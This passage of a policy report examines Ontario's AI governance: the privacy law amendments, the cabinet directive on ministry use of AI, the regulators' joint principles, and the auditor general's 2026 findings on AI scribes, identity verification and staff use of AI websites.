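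Christopher Parsons, director of research and technology in Kosseim's office, told a conference in April 2026 that the Act was "no more than an empty shell". He also called it a "highly laudable effort", according to *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026). His criticism is accurate for the AI part of the Act but too harsh for the Act as a whole, since the government had filed the other two regulations in March. Ministries and provincial agencies do have binding AI rules, but these come from a cabinet directive.

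### Changes to the privacy laws

Bill 194's amendments to FIPPA had more immediate effects. Since 1 July 2025, provincial institutions have had to prepare a privacy impact assessment before they collect personal information, and to notify the commissioner of serious privacy breaches. She can ask for copies of the assessments. The amendments also gave her new powers to issue orders, according to Mondaq. Previously, her office could only recommend remedies when a public body misused personal information.

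These rules apply to AI systems that use personal information, and the office has already applied privacy law to AI. Urosevic mentions its decision on biometric exam monitoring at McMaster University. But the amendments leave important gaps for AI. An institution must do an assessment when it collects information. If a ministry trains a model on data it already holds, it has to update its assessment only if it significantly changes the purpose for which it uses or discloses the data. A system that uses only de-identified data might need no assessment.

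In 2024, Kosseim had tried to close some of the gaps. She wanted institutions to update their assessments after other significant changes, such as changes to who has access to the data. She also objected that institutions could start collecting information before reducing the risks if reducing them first was "not possible", and she wanted to limit this exception to low-risk cases. According to Cardy, the legislature did not act on her concerns.

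In April 2026 the province passed Bill 97, a budget bill that extends similar privacy rules to MFIPPA institutions, as Kosseim had requested. WeirFoulds' *Bill 97 Explained* gives the start date as 1 January 2027. From then on, municipal institutions will have to prepare privacy impact assessments, and the commissioner will be able to review their information practices and make binding orders.

The same bill removed records held by ministers and their offices from FIPPA, retroactively to 1988, unless a public institution also has them. If a minister's staff discussed replacing caseworkers with an AI system, for example, the public might have no right to see records of those discussions. Kosseim told Global News that there "wouldn't be even a conversation" about whether such records should be public. The bill also ended her mandatory reviews of the data integration units that combine information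 from several sectors, although she can still choose to review them. In 2021 she had asked how much these units would use AI.

### The latest calls for law

After the Act passed, Kosseim focused on the regulations it depends on. On 12 June 2025, her office, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, warned about the use of AI "without clear rules or oversight" in a news release titled *Information and Privacy Commissioner urges government to close regulatory gaps*. In her annual report, published the same day, she urged the province to introduce meaningful and enforceable regulations and independent oversight of AI in the public sector, according to Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner asks province to fill legislative gaps*.

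The most recent call, on health care, came from Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators. They adopted *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026) on 15 September and announced it on 29 October in *Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026). They asked governments to review, amend or adopt legislation so that AI in health meets six principles, the same six that Kosseim had wanted in Bill 194. They also asked governments to legally require everyone who develops, buys or uses these systems to have an accountability framework based on robust risk assessments.

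The regulators were concerned that an AI system might re-identify patients by combining de-identified data with other information, or misdiagnose people from groups underrepresented in its training data. They also asked governments to consult privacy regulators meaningfully when drafting the rules, and to involve patients and marginalized groups.

Ontario could require hospitals to have accountability frameworks for AI without a new statute, by making a regulation under section 5 of the Act. It would need other legislation to impose the same duty on private clinics and the companies that develop health AI, because they are not public sector entities under the Act.

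## What rules do ministries follow now, and do they work?

Ontario's ministries and provincial agencies have had binding rules on AI since 1 December 2024, six days after Bill 194 received Royal Assent. The rules are in the Directive, which cabinet can change without a vote in the legislature. In May 2026 the province's auditor general reported that the ministry in charge of the Directive had not properly applied the rules to one of its own systems.

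### The Directive

Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* is an order under the Management Board of Cabinet Act. Management Board is the committee of ministers that oversees the government's internal operations. The Directive applies when a ministry or provincial agency wants to use AI to develop or deliver a policy, program or service, or to make decisions for one. It covers AI tools that the institution builds or buys, as well as publicly available online tools. It does not cover municipalities, hospitals, universities or school boards. The province now presents the Directive as part of the Framework, along with a public list of AI uses and the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, whose AI duties do not yet apply to anyone.

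The Directive has six principles. AI use must:

- benefit the people of Ontario
- be justified and proportionate, with reliable and valid systems
- be safe, secure and protective of privacy
- affirm human rights and not discriminate
- be transparent, with meaningful explanations of decisions
- be accountable and responsible

These principles are too general to settle much by themselves. Most of the practical work comes from a five-step process for managing risk:

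1. Document the problem that the AI should solve, and decide whether using AI is justified.
2. Identify the risks.
3. Assess them and determine a risk level.
4. Apply controls in proportion to that level.
5. Report on the system, monitor it and keep the assessment up to date.

Unlike the federal directive, Ontario's leaves the definitions of the risk levels and the controls for each to guidance. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a ministry completes a workbook on its proposed system, a steering committee endorses the project, and a council of information technology executives approves it. But the government had not yet decided who would track a project after approval, or how. This gap is significant because a system can stop working well long after it has been approved.

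Ministries must report their AI uses and the associated risks every year to the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which is responsible for the Directive. Agencies report to the ministries that oversee them. Institutions must disclose when members of the public are dealing directly with AI, such as a chatbot, or when AI is involved in a decision that directly affects them. They must also give those people an accessible way to ask about it.

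The Directive states that this "does not create a new avenue for seeking review of decisions". People can still use the appeals they already had, but they do not gain the redress that Kosseim recommended in 2021. In exceptional circumstances, Management Board can also exempt a ministry or agency from all or part of the Directive if that body makes a business case. The Directive does not require the government to publish these exemptions.

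An associate deputy minister must review the Directive at least every two years, so the first review was due by 1 December 2026. Ontario does not appear to have published one, though it may have done a review privately, since the Directive does not require it to publish the results. Neither the commissioner nor any other outside body has a role in these reviews.

### The public list of AI uses

The province took about a year to publish the list that the Directive requires. The list, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*, dates from around December 2025, and its edit history shows an update around June 2026. Each entry gives the system's purpose, launch date and data sources, and explains what role people play.

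In August 2026 the list had only three entries, according to the Government of Ontario's data file. One is a generative AI assistant for civil servants. Another, REGi, finds and counts the requirements in Ontario's nearly 3,500 statutes and regulations. The third is a chatbot that answers policy questions from more than 10,000 social assistance staff. All three are internal tools, and none makes decisions on its own.

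The list excludes so much that it is hard to know how complete it is. It leaves out agencies, even though they must publish their own lists under the Directive. It also omits systems that are not yet in use and systems the government considers too sensitive to disclose, for reasons such as security, law enforcement or commercial confidentiality. Systems that simply follow set rules are left out too, which would exclude the benefit program in Kosseim's 2021 example.

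The Auditor General of Ontario's table of the government's main AI systems as of September 2025 includes a chatbot that would let ServiceOntario staff ask questions about driver and vehicle transactions. It was due to launch in December 2025, but the public list had no entry for it in August 2026. The launch may have been late, or the chatbot may fall under an exclusion, but the public cannot tell which.

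### How the rules apply to a benefit tool

Suppose a ministry buys an AI tool that reads benefit applications and recommends to a caseworker whether to approve each one. The Directive requires the ministry to justify using the tool, assess the risks and apply controls. The ministry must also tell applicants that AI is involved and answer their questions about it. FIPPA further requires it to complete a privacy impact assessment before collecting applicants' personal information.

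The Directive would not apply to a city that used the same tool for one of its own benefit programs. The city must follow MFIPPA's general rules on personal information, but it will not have to prepare a privacy impact assessment until 1 January 2027. The Directive also would not apply to a hospital that used the tool to decide which patients get financial help, but FIPPA would already require the hospital to prepare a privacy impact assessment for the financial information it collects.

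| Duty | Ministry | City | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify the use of AI, assess its risks and apply controls | Yes | No | No |
| Report the use every year and list it publicly, unless an exclusion applies | Yes | No | No |
| Tell applicants that AI is involved | Yes | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty |
| Prepare a privacy impact assessment before collecting personal information | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
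| Offer a new way to have the decision reviewed | No | No | No |

The Ontario Human Rights Code prohibits discrimination in all three cases. But an applicant to the city or the hospital might never learn that AI was involved, and would then have little reason to suspect that it had discriminated against her.

Even in a ministry, it is not always clear when the duty to disclose applies, because the Directive does not specify how directly AI must be "involved in decision-making". The social assistance chatbot on the public list draws on legislation and policy documents and does not recommend decisions in individual cases. But if a caseworker refuses an applicant because the chatbot gave a wrong answer about who qualifies, AI has arguably been involved in the decision.

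### The joint principles of January 2026

On 21 January 2026, Kosseim's office and the Ontario Human Rights Commission released *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, guidance meant to fill part of the gap outside the ministries. It is for the whole public sector, including hospitals and universities. Kosseim had wanted its six principles, which range from validity and reliability to accountability, in Bill 194.

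The two regulators acted partly because the government had not made its AI regulations. In Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for 'responsible' use of artificial intelligence*, Kosseim said they "felt it was urgent to remind institutions of existing obligations". Her office was already receiving complaints about AI. *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, by the law professor Teresa Scassa, mentions the office's investigations of online exam monitoring, AI note-taking tools and campus vending machines with face detection.

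The joint principles are not binding, although they often use the word "must". The regulators "strongly encouraged" institutions to adopt them and said they would base their own assessments of how organizations use AI on them. An institution that ignores the principles therefore takes some risk if someone complains about its AI system, but the regulators can act only under the privacy and human rights laws.

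The joint principles ask for considerably more than the Directive does:

- **Testing.** Systems must meet independent testing standards before an institution uses them. The Directive requires only that a system work as intended once it is in use.
- **Automated decisions.** People should be able to have a human decide instead when an automated process is high-risk and could materially affect their well-being. For other automated decisions, they should have at least a right of review.
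- **Stopping unsafe systems.** Each institution should designate someone who is responsible for pausing or retiring a system that becomes unsafe or unreliable.
- **Oversight.** An independent body should be able to enforce the principles and order corrections, and employees should be able to report problems to it without fear of reprisal.

The Directive is more demanding than the joint principles in one respect. It requires a ministry to decide whether using AI is justified in the first place, a step the principles do not explicitly include.

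*IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, a letter from the IPC and OHRC to the Secretary of Cabinet, describes the regulators' joint principles and the Directive as complementary and says the principles make the Directive more specific. That description is diplomatic, because the applicant in the benefit example could probably insist on a human decision under the principles, whereas the Directive gives her no new way to challenge the result. An institution also cannot adopt the oversight principle on its own, since that would take legislation.

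### The auditor general's findings

Auditor General Shelley Spence published her audit on 12 May 2026. It covered January to November 2025, almost exactly the Directive's first year. Her staff interviewed officials, reviewed purchasing documents and data on staff use of AI, compared Ontario's AI strategy with those of other governments, and tested a selection of AI projects against the Directive. She published detailed results for only one of those projects, an identity verification system, and did not say how many ministries had completed their risk assessments or told the public about their AI. The audit is therefore better evidence of particular failures than of how well ministries comply overall.

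Some of the clearest failures involved everyday use of AI by government staff. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 of them visited about 400 AI websites. Microsoft Defender, a security tool, rated 244 of these sites five or lower out of ten, which the auditor treated as unsafe or unsecured. The ministry had not blocked many of them and had no controls to stop staff from accidentally uploading health card numbers or confidential contracts. The ratings measure risk and do not show that anyone leaked data, but the ministry would have had trouble telling because it did not monitor what staff did on the sites.

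By August 2025, only 1,800 of the government's 55,000 staff (3%) had taken its course on responsible AI use, which had been available since January 2024. The auditor considered the course comprehensive, but it was not mandatory.

The government had approved one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, which accounted for only 6% of staff use of such sites. When Spence's report came out, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, disputed this finding. "Co-Pilot is the product the public servants use," he said, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. Global News reported that, according to internal figures, more than 15,000 civil servants used Copilot every week, and that the government barred staff from most other chatbots. These figures are consistent with the audit, since thousands of people can use Copilot while most use of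 AI sites happens elsewhere. A ban also has limited effect if staff can still open the banned sites on government computers.

The ministry accepted all five of the auditor's recommendations to it. It said it had since blocked high-risk AI websites and that Copilot had reached about 23,000 monthly users. It promised only to "determine appropriate measures" to ensure that all staff take the training course. The auditor has not verified these claims and will check them in a follow-up report in two years. Crawford also said the IT department would speak to staff found using unapproved sites, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing* (2026).

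The Document Verification Service was a more direct test of the Directive. It uses facial recognition to confirm people's identities when they register for online government services, and it may later control online access to social assistance and health programs. The vendor tested it on 214 people in 2022, a group that the vendor's own report called "too small" and not diverse enough. In 2023 the vendor tested whether the system could detect fake faces, but only on people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, the ministry did not challenge these limitations and had no plan for more representative tests or for monitoring bias after launch. As a result, the system might reject people from some groups more often than others.

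The vendor's tests were older than the Directive, but the ministry could have asked for new ones before launching the service. It later said it was introducing the service in phases, with more diverse testers and an in-person alternative.

The auditor treated representative test data as a requirement of the Directive. The published Directive has no such rule, so the requirement probably comes from the more detailed guidance for ministries. If so, people who read only the Directive cannot tell what ministries must do in practice.

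### AI note-taking for clinicians

The auditor's most alarming results were for "AI scribes", tools that record a medical appointment and draft the clinician's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors to sell them to health care providers. The Directive does not cover most of these health care providers, and they can also buy scribes from other vendors.

As part of the selection process, Supply Ontario gave each vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the notes that the systems produced. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors:

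- 12 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 9 made things up, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests.
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 of those did so in both.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these tools make mistakes in practice. The test may also have been easier than real use, because the vendors produced the notes themselves. They had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but Supply Ontario did not watch the systems work, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

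The vendors won approval anyway, because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score (20 of 530 points), while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Bidders needed 371 points, with no minimum in any category, so a bidder with no points for accuracy, security or bias controls could still have passed with 407. Eleven of the approved vendors had not submitted independent security audits or certifications, and five had not submitted threat and privacy assessments.

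Crawford objected that the errors occurred only in testing. "That's not actually in operational use with doctors," he told reporters, according to CHCH. But he also said that doctors were using the tools and saving five to seven hours a week. Spence replied that her own doctor had used one during a recent visit. Crawford is right that the audit did not measure errors in real appointments, but the errors came from systems that the province later approved.

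His better argument, reported by CP24, was that doctors still make the final decisions. A doctor who reads the notes carefully should notice the wrong drug, but she may not notice a missing detail as easily, especially if she uses the tool because she is short of time. OntarioMD, which helped evaluate the tools, has told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

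Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in future purchases. It argued that the existing weights were appropriate when combined with the requirements vendors had to meet first. But vendors had only needed to declare that they met those requirements. The agency did agree to set minimum scores and to require the results of bias tests. It also said it would look into whether future tools could require clinicians to confirm they had reviewed the notes.

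### A strategy without prohibitions

The Auditor General of Ontario also reviewed the AI strategy that the government adopted in November 2024 for its own operations. Ontario was ahead of most provinces in having a strategy, but the auditor found that it lacked detailed initiatives, timelines, measurable outcomes and dedicated funding. It also did not address the environmental effects of AI, unlike the strategies of all the other jurisdictions in the comparison.

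The ministry had not identified any uses of AI that the government should prohibit, although Kosseim had encouraged the province to consider this in 2021. The Directive does not ban any use of AI outright. Spence pointed, as Kosseim had in 2024, to the European Union's bans, which include one on AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities.

The ministry agreed to improve the strategy, with clearer priorities and a timeline for regular reviews, but did not mention prohibitions in its response. Ontario's new AI Industrial Strategy is a separate plan for the whole economy. According to the Canadian Shield Institute's *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026), the plan offers "public-trust frameworks", some of which do not exist yet, instead of legislation on AI.
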